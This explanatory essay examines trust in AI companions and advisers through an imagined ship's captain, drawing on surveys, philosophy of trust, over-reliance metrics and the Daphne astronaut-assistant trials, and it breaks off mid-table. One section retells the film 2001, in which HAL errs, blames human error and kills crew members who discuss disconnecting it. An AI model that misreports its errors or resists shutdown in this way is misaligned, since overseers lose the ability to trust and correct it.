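# Trust in AI companions and advisers: anthropomorphism, over-reliance and the loss of oversight

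## The captain, the ship's AI and the claims to be tested

An AI adviser is an artificial intelligence system whose answers a person uses to make their own decisions. An AI companion is one that a person talks to for company or support, whatever its makers built it for. These are roles, and since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into general use, one program has often filled both. Researchers have studied for decades how far people trust machines that advise them, and more recently how people grow attached to machines that talk. A newer question is what happens to a person's judgement when their adviser is also their companion. The common answer is that a human-like manner leads to trust, trust leads to familiarity, and people stop checking a machine they know well.

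### The captain

The example in this section is an imaginary captain who is months from port with a small crew and one AI system. The AI plans the ship's routes and diagnoses faults in the machinery. In the evenings, the captain talks with it about the crew, home and whether she handled a quarrel well. The ship could be crossing an ocean or travelling between planets, and in either case help from outside comes late or not at all.

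The captain has few equals to confide in. Everyone else aboard takes her orders, and if she shares her doubts with the second engineer, the whole crew may soon hear of them. The AI makes recommendations, but she has final authority and is responsible for the result. She also cannot easily verify some of the AI's answers. She can check a position against a second instrument, but if the AI attributes a vibration in the main engine to a worn bearing that will last until port, she would have to stop the engine and open it to find out whether that is right.

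The ship's AI is a conversational AI of the kind now familiar ashore. It runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to estimate which words are likely to come next in any passage. The model answers a question by generating a likely continuation, a fragment at a time. A raw model might continue a question with more questions, so the developers train it further on examples and ratings of good replies, until it responds like a helpful and courteous person. They can also connect it to other software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes such systems as agents, which can carry out tasks of several steps as well as answer questions, using external structures that give the model access to tools. On the ship, the tools would be the charts, the engine sensors and the maintenance log.

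In this design, the same model is both adviser and companion, and it diagnoses the bearing in the same voice it uses to sympathise about the quarrel. A fluent sentence about the bearing may be based on sensor readings or only on how such sentences usually read, and the captain may not be able to tell which from the wording.

People ashore already mix the roles of assistant and companion. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT or Replika and interviewed 30. All survey respondents had used one of the two for more than three hours a week for at least a month. OpenAI presents ChatGPT mainly as an assistant for tasks, and Replika's makers market it as a companion, but some people confided in ChatGPT and some used Replika as a writing assistant. Users of both liked human-like qualities, such as personal replies, and qualities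 no human friend has, such as constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance. Constant availability would also appeal to a captain awake at three in the morning. The study is good evidence that people mix the roles, but it can't show how often they do, because the researchers sought out heavy users.

Oversight, in a case like hers, means being able and willing to notice when the system is wrong and overrule it. To be able to, she needs knowledge, time, and an instrument or colleague that does not depend on the AI. Being willing means using them even when the answer sounds right. Her rank guarantees neither, since a captain who approves every recommendation unread has the same formal authority as one who checks them all.

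### How many people use AI for advice and for company

Published figures range from 4% to 72%, largely because researchers count different things and ask different people. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), asked 5,119 American adults in February whether they ever use AI chatbots, and for what. Of all adults, 49% used chatbots, 42% used them to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 10% "for emotional support or advice" and 4% "for companionship", which respondents defined for themselves. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026) splits the same answers by age. It reports that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. For companionship, the shares are 7% and 1%.

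*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, gives a much larger figure, classing 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". The term covers anyone who uses a language model at least occasionally and has, in the past six months, used it for any of seven purposes, including personal advice, company when lonely, romantic chat and amusement. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, report that 66% of these users had entertained themselves with AI, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters and 20% had turned to it when lonely. That is about 10% of online adults for personal advice and about 5% for company when lonely, close to the 10% and 4% that Gottfried and colleagues found. The two surveys therefore roughly agree when they count the same uses, even though 27% is nearly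 seven times 4%.

The wording of a question can affect the answers even within one survey. When Rainie and Husser offered their companion users three descriptions of their relationship with AI, 17% picked the one about a friend or confidante, but 31% said yes when asked simply whether they considered AI a friend.

The British figure is broader again because it combines companionship, emotional support and social interaction. In the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, 33% of 2,028 participants had used AI for any of these purposes in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The highest figures are for teenagers. Davidson (2026), in *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, cites a 2025 Common Sense Media report in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so at least a few times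 a month. Davidson counts digital pets and social robots as AI companions, as well as chatbots, so these percentages are not safely comparable with the ones for adults.

Personal use of chatbots looks small when measured by messages or conversations instead of people. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of 1 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance, meaning that the user wanted a view on what to do next and not just information. For ChatGPT, the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* gives 1.9% of messages to relationships and personal reflection, and so lists AI as "our therapist and companion" among the myths. That conclusion seems too quick, because someone who sends forty messages about work and one about her marriage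 has still confided in the chatbot, and 1.9% of 2.5 billion messages is more than 47 million a day.

The overlap between companion and adviser matters more to the captain's case than any of these totals. Among the companion users Rainie and Husser surveyed, 72% had also used AI for research, 48% had used it for practical advice on everyday situations, and 53% regularly used only one chatbot. Many of them probably confide in the same program they ask for facts.

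### HAL 9000 and CIMON

Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey* dramatises the captain's problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *When We Go to Mars, Will We Have a Real-Life HAL 9000* describes the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, as mission control, life support and sixth member of the crew all at once. HAL also plays chess with the astronauts and talks with them in a mild, considerate voice. In *Daisy, Daisy, I'm Crazy*, an essay on HAL as an AI assistant, Szczerbakiewicz (2026) suggests that its apparent emotions may be a by-product of its programmed role as companion on a lonely mission, though he grants that the film gives contradictory signs. The crew therefore have two reasons to trust HAL, its manner and its record. No computer of its series has ever made a mistake, and HAL calls itself "foolproof and incapable of error".

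Then HAL predicts that a unit in the ship's antenna system will fail. The astronauts fetch the unit, test it and find nothing wrong. On Earth, mission control runs the problem on a twin computer and finds that HAL has made an error. HAL blames the disagreement on human error. The astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL where they think it can't hear them, and after that HAL starts killing the crew.

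HAL's wrong prediction about the antenna unit is closer to the captain's situation than the killing is. HAL's manner did not change when it was wrong, and the crew learned of the error from a test bench and a second computer. The captain has no second computer ashore, or none that can answer in time. A real crew near Mars would have much the same problem, since a reply from Earth could take up to 40 minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The article quotes NASA's former chief scientist Ellen Stofan as saying that "we need a nice HAL". Jeremy Frank, a NASA computer scientist interviewed for the same article, recommends that astronauts treat the AI as another part of the ship that will sometimes give them false information. The film isn't evidence of how real crews behave. Frank's advice may be harder to follow after months of pleasant conversation, but that would need to be tested.

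CIMON (Crew Interactive Mobile Companion), a small real-world counterpart to HAL, has since flown in space. It is a talking plastic sphere the size of a medicine ball, with a screen for a face. Airbus' *Project CIMON* (2018) describes how the company built it for the German space agency DLR and how the astronaut Alexander Gerst first switched it on aboard the International Space Station, on 15 November 2018. In a session of about 90 minutes, CIMON moved and turned in every direction, located Gerst's face and turned its own towards it. It displayed instructions for a school experiment on crystallisation and a video about the Rubik's cube, played a piece of music, and photographed and filmed him. CIMON needed a satellite link to process language, and a captain months from port could not count on one. The link carried Gerst's speech to IBM's Watson software in Frankfurt, which turned it into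 text, interpreted it and returned a spoken answer, with a signal delay of 0.4 seconds each way.

Airbus's project manager spoke of "social assistance systems" for extreme conditions, and Judith-Irina Buchheim, a scientific adviser to the project, hoped that a "partner and assistant" would reduce astronauts' workload and so their stress. Airbus reports no measurement of Gerst's stress, of his trust in CIMON, or of what he would have done with a wrong answer, and a demonstration with one astronaut could hardly have supplied one. Axiom Space's *CIMON*, a short description of the pilot study, lists as one aim designing machines that are easy for people to "use and rely on". Engineers have good reason to want such machines, but the study's stated aims concern ease of reliance rather than accuracy, and a machine that is easy to rely on can still be wrong.

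### The chain of claims

The popular worry about a captain like this one runs together several claims that are worth pulling apart.

1. A human-like manner leads people to attribute a mind to the machine, a form of what psychologists call anthropomorphism. The AI's kind remarks give the captain the sense that it understands her.
2. Attributing a mind leads to trust. Since it seems to understand and to care, she expects it to serve her ends.
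3. Trust, which is an attitude, leads to reliance, which is behaviour. Expecting good advice, she acts on it.
4. Long acquaintance leads to less checking. By the fourth month she no longer compares its positions with the second instrument.
5. Less checking leads to undetected error. The diagnosis of the bearing is wrong, and nobody finds out until the engine stops.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. The captain may be sure that the AI has no mind and still trust its navigation because of its record. She may trust it and still take her own readings, from habit or because the owners insist. The fourth claim could be true even if the first three were false. Months with a silent autopilot might make her check less carefully, just as much as months with a talkative AI, in which case the human-like manner would make no difference. The fifth depends on how often the adviser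 is wrong and whether a check would have caught the mistake, since leaving a correct answer unchecked does no immediate harm.

A long chain is also less likely to hold than it seems. If each of the five links held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in about one case in three.

So each link has to be tested separately and in a different way. An experimenter can vary a system's manner directly, by giving one group a chatty system and another a plain one with identical advice. Four months of evening conversation are much harder to reproduce in a laboratory. Surveys are of limited help with the later links. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 46% of companion users had "complete" or "a lot" of trust in the information and advice they get from AI, but this measures their attitude and doesn't show what they do when the advice is wrong.

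## Whether an AI can be trusted or only relied on

The worry about the captain assumes that her trust in the AI leads her to rely on it. Some philosophers object to the trust itself, because they think people can rely on a machine but can't properly trust one. In their view, the captain is mistaken to trust her ship's AI even before it gives her any bad advice. Whether they are right depends on what trust is, and definitions of trust differ more than they first seem to.

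### Trust and reliance

Much of the research on automation starts from a definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation where that person is uncertain and vulnerable. The captain would not need to trust anyone about the bearing if she could see for herself that it was sound, or if its failure would do her no harm. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, and its circumstances too unpredictable, for anyone to understand it completely. A large language model connected to a ship's engine sensors fits that description well.

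Reliance means acting on the system's output. The captain relies on the AI when she keeps the engine running because of its diagnosis, whatever she feels about it.

The other standard definition comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the truster, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Willingness is closer to action than expectation is, so two researchers who both write "trust" may be measuring different things.

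Mayer and colleagues also name three grounds on which people trust someone. Ability is skill at the job in question, benevolence is concern for the truster's interests, and integrity is holding to principles the truster finds acceptable. *The path(s) to employee trust in direct supervisor* (2016), a later study of workers and their bosses, credits the model with separating trust, which belongs to the truster, from trustworthiness, which is made up of these three qualities of the person trusted.

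The captain gets evidence about these qualities at different times of day. If the AI has diagnosed four faults, and the engineers found what it had described each time they opened the machinery, she has some evidence of its ability. Its kindness about the quarrel looks like evidence of benevolence. Even if it were, she couldn't infer from it that the AI understands bearings, just as a devoted friend may know nothing about engines.

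A ship's officer can rely on an AI without trusting it. Suppose it has twice been wrong about a pump, and she no longer expects much of its diagnoses. Opening the engine in heavy weather would still be more dangerous than running on, so she follows its advice to keep running and posts an engineer to feel the bearing housing every hour. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, describes shoppers who learn that someone has put poison in food on the shelves of the local shop. They may have to keep buying there, but they now do so with suspicion.

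She can also trust the AI without relying on it. For example, the owners may order her to steer by her own readings even though she fully expects the AI's position to be right.

### The argument that trusting an AI is a mistake

Baier argued that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their goodwill. You therefore accept that they could harm you but expect that they won't, and you can feel betrayed if that goodwill turns out to be missing. Kant's neighbours merely relied on him when they used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because his habits had nothing to do with them.

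Later philosophers kept the contrast and changed the ingredient. Katherine Hawley put commitment in the place of goodwill. As Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, summarises her view, trusting someone means taking them to have committed themselves to doing something and relying on them to do it. The argument about AI works with either ingredient:

1. To trust someone, and not merely rely on them, is to expect goodwill or a kept commitment. If they fail, the truster can feel betrayed and not just disappointed.
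2. An AI has no goodwill and makes no commitments.
3. So people can rely on an AI but cannot properly trust it, and anyone who does trust it has mistaken what kind of thing it is.

Ryan (2020) gives the fullest version of this argument in *In AI We Trust*, which objects to guidelines from a European Commission expert group that recommended trust in AI. He sorts theories of trust into three families, all of which require the truster to have confidence in the other party, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. Ryan accepts that people can meet these conditions with an AI. Affective theories also require the trusted party to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, which Ryan says is impossible for a system without feelings. Normative theories require it to be something that can appropriately be blamed, and he says an AI can't be. Only rational theories remain,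 which treat trust as a prediction from evidence, and Ryan considers this reliance rather than trust. He argues that a computer that won't start, a lift that is out of order or a dog that tears up the couch can disappoint people but not betray them.

Ryan also thinks that calling AI trustworthy does harm, because it encourages people to see the machine as a person and draws responsibility away from those who build and use it. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the Commission's expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" (quoted in *Keep Trusting*, a paper on the dispute).

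People can still trust an AI even if this conclusion is right. A captain who believes that the AI wishes her well, and counts on that, trusts it in Baier's sense whether or not it deserves her trust. Ryan allows for this and calls it misplaced trust. If the argument succeeds, it shows that she is making an error, but the error could still be common and affect what she does next.

### Whether trust needs goodwill or commitment

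The account that bases trust on goodwill was the first to fail. The philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor simply because the doctor is professional, without considering whether the doctor cares about them. An account based on commitment handles that case better, since doctors take on duties even to patients they dislike.

Nguyen's objection goes further, because he thinks one kind of trust attributes neither goodwill nor commitment to anything. An experienced climber trusts the rope in the sense that he has stopped wondering whether it will hold, while a terrified beginner hangs from it but still wonders. On Nguyen's definition, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. This attitude combines a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will perform with a further disposition to turn aside doubts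 about accepting it. Strong enough evidence can still overcome these dispositions, so trust of this kind comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt.

He gives an example from his own life. After a driver lost control and hit him head-on, he could no longer trust other drivers. He relied on them as much as before, and his opinion of their goodwill hadn't changed, but he had lost the ability to drive without thinking about them.

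An account like this has to explain why people talk of being betrayed by objects. Nguyen argues that people stop questioning things in order to build them into their own functioning, much as they use their memory or their hands. Steering that fails is more of a shock than a bookshelf that collapses, because the steering had become part of how the driver moved. A follower of Baier can reply that "the ground betrayed me" is only a figure of speech. Nguyen disagrees, but he adds that the word matters less than what it describes. After an earthquake, people rely on the ground as much as ever, but they have still lost something.

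That seems right, and it refutes the claim that all trust expects goodwill or commitment. Some trust may still expect them, as Nguyen acknowledges. *Caveat usor* (2023) takes a similar position on AI. It argues that some forms of trust require feelings or a moral standing that present systems lack, but that people can hold the unquestioning attitude towards an AI as they can towards a rope. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, likewise describes a basic form of trust that people extend to objects and surroundings as well as to one another.

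The unquestioning attitude is the more worrying of the two kinds for a captain who is supposed to be checking, because it means not asking questions. It is also hard to notice in oneself. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who lectures on how unreliable memory is but never doubts her own recollection of breakfast. The captain could likewise tell the first officer that language models make things up, then enter the AI's next course without checking it.

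If trust is defined as not questioning, the claim that trust reduces checking is nearly true by definition, and an experiment could hardly refute it. Under Lee and See's definition, an experiment could refute the claim, because a person can expect a good result and check anyway.

Theories that treat trust as a prediction challenge the same premise in a different way. In one version, the truster predicts that the other person will look after her interests because doing so serves their own. The captain expects the ship's food supplier to send safe tins because poisoning crews is bad for business. Baier would call that reliance, and she says much the same about depending on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits. Ryan uses the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff decently only because he fears legal action. The staff can predict his behaviour, but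 they would hardly call him trustworthy. Ryan also borrows O'Neill's argument that trust can't just be a forecast from someone's record, because people sometimes make peace with, or forgive, those whose record is bad.

Both examples show that prediction leaves out something people value in each other, but not that the captain needs it from a navigation system. The employer example also shows how a forecast can fail. His good behaviour will last only as long as his fear does, so anyone predicting it needs to understand what produces it. With an AI, that is hard even for its makers. And if the forecast is about interests, it is odd to make it about the AI, since the clearest interests in the case belong to the company that sells it.

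### Whether an AI can have anything like a commitment

The claim that present systems lack goodwill is the safer half of the second premise. Whether any AI has feelings is a separate dispute. The captain can't settle it from the AI's kind words, because its developers trained it to reply courteously whether or not it feels anything.

Commitment is less clear-cut. Developers can train a model to admit that it doesn't know, or to warn the user when a sensor reading looks unreliable. If the training works, the model will do this across thousands of conversations, including those in which the user would prefer a different answer. This disposition has effects similar to those of a promise. Two proposals come close to treating it as enough for trust, without requiring the system to care about anyone. Kara describes both in an article on trust in AI. Simion and Kelp hold that an AI system is trustworthy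 if it reliably fulfils its intended function within ethically acceptable limits. Jacovi and colleagues propose "contractual trust", which is grounded in expected performance and perceived risk.

The objection is that a promise gives the other person a claim as well as making behaviour predictable. If the first officer promises to watch the bearing temperature overnight and falls asleep, he has wronged the captain and owes her an explanation. A conversational AI can produce the same promise word for word even if no program will be running to read the temperature. If nobody watches the bearing, the fault lies with whoever designed the system to make that offer, or with whoever failed to check that it could do the job. A third party can also retrain the AI to remove its disposition to keep its word without asking the captain, but nobody can remove the first officer's promise that way. Ryan's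 premise therefore holds up on this point, because trained dispositions support predictions, sometimes very good ones, but don't supply the accountability that makes a commitment worth having.

Perhaps, then, the captain really trusts the developer. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that trust in an AI assistant has two targets, the assistant and the company behind it, and that users need to consider the competence and alignment of both. Competence means that the assistant can do the task and the company can build and maintain it properly. Alignment means that the aims and incentives of both fit the user's own. A company might build a capable assistant and still design its manner to exploit lonely people. Manzini and colleagues say users should look for evidence in the assistant's design, the company's practices and checks by outside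 bodies. All six researchers worked at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, when they wrote this, so they were describing when people should trust the kind of product their employer makes. Their standard is still hard for developers to meet.

Ryan would accept much of this. He says that users of the auction site eBay trust the company and its staff, and only rely on the algorithms. The disagreement is over whether the word "trust" should also apply to the assistant. Manzini and colleagues concede that attributing motives to an AI may be a category error, but they argue that reliance is also a poor fit. In the philosophers' strict sense, relying on something means predicting it from its regular behaviour, and AI systems are often opaque and irregular. Because trust involves uncertainty, they conclude that the concept can apply to AI.

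This is the weakest step in their case, because uncertainty may be necessary for trust but isn't sufficient. Farmers depend on weather that nobody can forecast a month ahead, and Nguyen observes that when it fails them they feel disappointed, not betrayed. Perhaps we should rely less on an unpredictable machine, rather than call our reliance trust.

Trust in the developer also doesn't cover everything the captain needs to know. Nguyen points out that a manufacturer's good intentions are little help to a climber deciding whether to use an old rope, because the climber needs to know whether this rope will still hold after what has happened to it. He adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often don't understand how their products work inside. Even if the captain has every reason to think the developer honest and skilful, her AI could still misread her engine's vibration because someone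 fitted a sensor badly.

### A rope, a dog, a surgeon and a software update

The table sets out whether someone can properly have each of the attitudes in dispute towards four things on which the captain might depend.

| | Expecting goodwill | Expecting a kept commitment | Not questioning | Predicting performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing rope | No | No | Yes, after long use | Yes, from its age and condition |
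| Dog | Perhaps | No | Yes, if its owner sleeps while it guards the door | Yes, in familiar situations |
| Ship's surgeon | Yes, but the patient can do without it | Yes | Yes, if the patient takes the pills without asking | Yes, from training and record |
| Ship's AI, the day after an update | No | Only from its developer | Not until someone has tested it | Weakly |

Ryan groups the dog with the computer and the lift, which is awkward because dogs seem to become attached to people and to turn on others. On Baier's account, that is roughly what someone needs in order to count on their goodwill. But even if the ship's dog loved the captain, she couldn't trust it to keep a lookout for other ships, because it has no idea what she needs and can't undertake to provide it. Similarly, an AI that cared about her would be of little use on the bridge if it lacked the ability to help.

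The difficulty of checking doesn't by itself separate people from machines, since the captain can no more verify the surgeon's diagnosis of her abdomen than the AI's diagnosis of the engine. But the surgeon has a licence he can lose, and his profession sets standards for him. Manzini and colleagues describe what some philosophers call confidence, in which a person knows nothing of a doctor's motives and depends on the rules and certificates that govern doctors. Passengers on an inspected ship are in much the same position. If the surgeon operated drunk, the captain could also hold him to account in person, and he would understand why.

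Nguyen's account is most useful for software updates. He warns that the basic working of a tool such as Google's search engine can change without its users knowing, and that for people who have stopped questioning it, this changes part of their own thinking. A rope usually ages slowly, and a climber can feel it for damage. An update could change overnight how the ship's AI interprets vibration. The next morning it might greet the captain in the same voice and ask whether she has made up with the second engineer. Everything she recognises it by would be the same, but none of it would show whether the AI still diagnoses bearings as it did last week. She would continue not to question it unless something interrupted the habit.

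### What follows for the captain's duty to check

If Baier, Hawley and Ryan are right about trust, the AI's warmth over months of conversation gives the captain no reason to check it less, though its record can. A long friendship with the first officer might reasonably lead her to check him less, since he knows that she depends on him and cares about letting her down. Baier also treats trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with some particular thing. Someone who confides her troubles to a friend trusts the friend to listen and keep the secret, not to manage her affairs. Likewise, the captain can talk to the AI about home without trusting it to run the engine room.

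The view that an AI can only be relied on, not trusted, provides no rule for how much to check it. The view is compatible with checking constantly and with never checking at all. People ride in lifts every day without looking at the cable, and nobody thinks them careless, because an inspector checks it for them.

A theory of trust as prediction gives a rough rule. The captain should check more where the record is thin and an error would be serious. She may have compared the AI's position with a second instrument five hundred times, while the engineers have opened the engine to test its diagnoses only four times, so she should doubt what it says about a bearing more than what it says about the ship's position. Only answers that somebody checked belong in the record. Fifty untested diagnoses followed by fifty days without a breakdown are weak evidence, because a bearing can be failing long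 before it stops an engine. After an update, she has to start rebuilding part of the record.

Nguyen thinks that creatures with limited attention have to put some matters out of mind, so he would not ask the captain to question everything. If she doubted every reading, she would get too little rest. On his account, she has a duty to decide what to stop questioning, and to question it again when it changes. A rule of checking whenever something feels wrong would work badly, because the unquestioning attitude includes a tendency to dismiss such feelings. She would do better to schedule checks in advance and add one after every update.

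Evidence about the developer can reduce this work, but the captain has to gather most of it before she sails. At sea she can't inspect the company's practices or commission an outside test, and a certificate covers only the version the inspectors examined.

None of this requires her to stop trusting the AI altogether. Trust, as Mayer and colleagues define it, involves being willing to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor the other party, so she can trust the AI and still monitor it when possible. People can take checking as an insult, and the surgeon may become less willing to help if she recounts his instruments after every operation. If Ryan is right that nothing matters to the AI, she can check its work as often as she likes without hurting it, although she may feel rude doing so after four months of evening conversations.

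## Telling justified reliance from over-reliance

A captain who follows her AI's advice almost every time may be right to do so, if the AI is almost always right. Whether she relies on it too much depends on what she does the few times it is wrong. An observer can't learn that from how warmly she speaks of the AI, or even from how often she takes its advice.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability on the task at hand. Suppose the AI gives the ship's position correctly 99 times in 100, and the captain expects about that. Her trust is high and well calibrated. Suppose also that the AI is right about the causes of engine vibration only half the time, but she expects it to be right three times in four. She trusts it too much about engine vibration, even though she trusts it less on that than on the ship's position.

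The same person can therefore trust the same system too much on one task and too little on another. If her trust is measured with a single overall score, the two errors could cancel out and make her trust look appropriate.

Good calibration is not enough for good decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure trust and reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. It says people rely on an AI appropriately when they can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice and act accordingly. A captain who knows that one in ten of an AI's diagnoses is wrong is perfectly calibrated about its diagnoses in general, but she may not be able to tell which ones are wrong.

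### Two hundred pieces of advice

Suppose the AI advises the captain on 200 decisions during the voyage, each with two options, such as whether to stop a pump or keep it running. The AI is right 180 times. The captain follows 171 of the 180 right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Because there are only two options, she decides correctly when she rejects wrong advice, so she makes 171 + 2 = 173 correct decisions, compared with 180 if she had always followed the AI.

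The first officer gets the same advice on the same decisions. He also follows 171 of the right answers, but he follows only 8 of the wrong ones and rejects the other 12, so he makes the right decision 171 + 12 = 183 times.

| | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeying | 180 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
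| Captain | 171 | 9 | 18 | 2 | 173 |
| First officer | 171 | 9 | 8 | 12 | 183 |

The under-reliance rate is the share of correct advice that a person rejects, which is 9 in 180, or 5%, for both the captain and the first officer. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, which is 18 in 20, or 90%, for the captain and 8 in 20, or 40%, for the first officer.

The captain uses her own judgement, overruling the AI 11 times, but 9 of the answers she rejected were right. Compared with always following the AI, a person gains one right decision for each wrong answer they reject and loses one for each right answer they reject. Overruling the AI therefore improves a person's results only if more than half of the answers they reject are wrong. For the first officer, 12 of the 21 rejected answers were wrong, which is just over half.

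Being able to tell good advice from bad matters more here than the general level of trust, so simply trusting the AI less is not the remedy for the captain. The first officer follows it less often than the captain, 179 times against 189. But suppose the second engineer also follows it 179 times and chooses which answers to reject by drawing lots. He would follow about 161 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and decide correctly about 163 times. He would rely on the AI as often as the first officer but make about 20 more mistakes.

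Real decisions are more complicated than the example. If a vibration has six possible causes, the captain can rightly reject the AI's diagnosis and still choose another wrong one, so rejecting bad advice helps less. The count also gives every decision equal weight, although one wrong answer about the engine could do more harm than a dozen about the pumps.

### Measuring how far advice moves a person

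Counting how often people follow an AI's advice exaggerates its influence, because they would have made some of the same choices alone. Many researchers therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice and a final answer afterwards. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this method to studies of advice between people, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do with the advice.

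*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out several measures of this kind. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their answer to match the AI's. Two other measures also depend on which answer was correct. Relative positive AI reliance is how often the person switches when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative positive self-reliance is how often the person keeps their answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

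Suppose the captain writes down her own view first and disagrees with the AI on 30 two-option decisions. The AI is right in 20 of them, and she switches to its answer in 16 of those, so her positive AI reliance is 80%. She is right in the other 10 but keeps her answer in only 3, so her positive self-reliance is 30%. Her overall switch fraction is 23 in 30, or 77%, which doesn't show that she switches almost as often when she is right as when she is wrong. It looks reasonable because the AI is right in two-thirds of the disagreements.

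For estimates on a scale, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If the captain thinks the bearing will last 10 more days, the AI estimates 30, and she settles on 25, the weight is (25 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.75. She has moved three-quarters of the way towards the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it outright. The weight is undefined when the AI's estimate matches her own, because the formula would then divide by zero.

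Whether a weight of 0.75 is good or bad depends on how long the bearing lasts. If it lasts 28 days, she was wise to move so far, and if it lasts 12, she was badly misled. If it lasts 20, she and the AI were each 10 days out and her compromise was only 5 days out, so following the advice partway was better than following it fully or ignoring it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* points out that, in general, such measures describe how people rely on AI. To find out whether that reliance is appropriate, researchers often measure the response to good and bad advice separately.

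### When a check is worth its cost

The captain can't sort good advice from bad by thinking harder if she lacks the information. Often she has to go and look, and looking takes time. A simple rule is to check when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that the check would catch the error, L is the loss she would avoid by catching it, and c is the cost of the check.

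Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI is wrong to expect the worn bearing to last until port, and that opening the engine would reveal the mistake four times in five. If the engine fails at sea, the ship drifts for three weeks, or about 500 hours. Checking therefore saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 500 = 20 hours and takes 6 hours with the engine stopped, so she should open the engine. Counting the danger to the crew from drifting would strengthen the case for checking, while a storm would raise c and might reverse the conclusion.

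Suppose the AI says that the spare lamps are in the forward store, again with a 5% chance of error. If it is wrong, somebody wastes a ten-minute walk. Checking the inventory would certainly catch any error but would take two minutes. The check would save an average of 0.05 × 1 × 10 = 0.5 minutes, so she should just send someone to the forward store.

The term d is easy to forget. If someone has fitted the vibration sensor badly, rereading it will never reveal the error, so d is zero and the check is worthless, however serious the decision.

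The hardest number to estimate is p, the chance that the AI is wrong about the bearings. With the figures above, opening the engine is worthwhile unless p is below 1.5%. The engineers have tested four of the AI's diagnoses, and all four were right, but an AI that was wrong half the time would still get four in a row right one time in sixteen. To be reasonably sure that p was below 1.5%, the captain would need about 200 tested diagnoses without a mistake, which is more than she will get by opening her own engine. She has to take the figure from someone else's tests or assume a pessimistic one. Each check she makes also adds to the record of the AI's accuracy, a benefit the rule leaves out.

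### The trials of Daphne

Researchers at Texas A&M University have tested an AI adviser in conditions fairly close to the captain's. Daphne-AT, usually called Daphne, is a virtual assistant for astronauts who are too far from Earth to get help in time. It monitors readings from the life-support equipment, suggests which fault might explain them and recommends a procedure. Most of its answers come from a knowledge graph, a kind of database that links components to their known faults and remedies.

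*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 12 people who had a background in science or engineering. They resolved an average of 4.1 out of five simulated faults with Daphne and 2.7 out of five without it. Their mental workload score was about 46 with Daphne and 66 without. More than 70% of them considered Daphne reliable and trustworthy.

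The team then took Daphne to HERA, the Human Exploration Research Analog, a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews of four live for 45 days as if on a space mission. Texas A&M Engineering reports that Daphne made no significant difference there to how long crews took to resolve faults. Daniel Selva, who led the project, told the podcast network TWiT in August 2025 that the contrast with the laboratory results was one of the main surprises.

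Selva suggests several reasons. The HERA crews were professionals with more experience and more training on the equipment. They also had a better alternative to Daphne, a one-page emergency chart that matched patterns of readings to faults and procedures. People in the laboratory who worked without Daphne had a manual of about ten pages. Selva thinks that for a familiar fault the chart may be just as good as Daphne, and perhaps faster. An AI adviser is less useful to people who already have a good alternative.

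The researchers also asked how far people trusted Daphne. They used a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) introduced in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. It has 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", and people rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, reports these average scores, each with its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the average:

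| Setting | People | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, working alone | 12 | 30.67 ± 2.83 |
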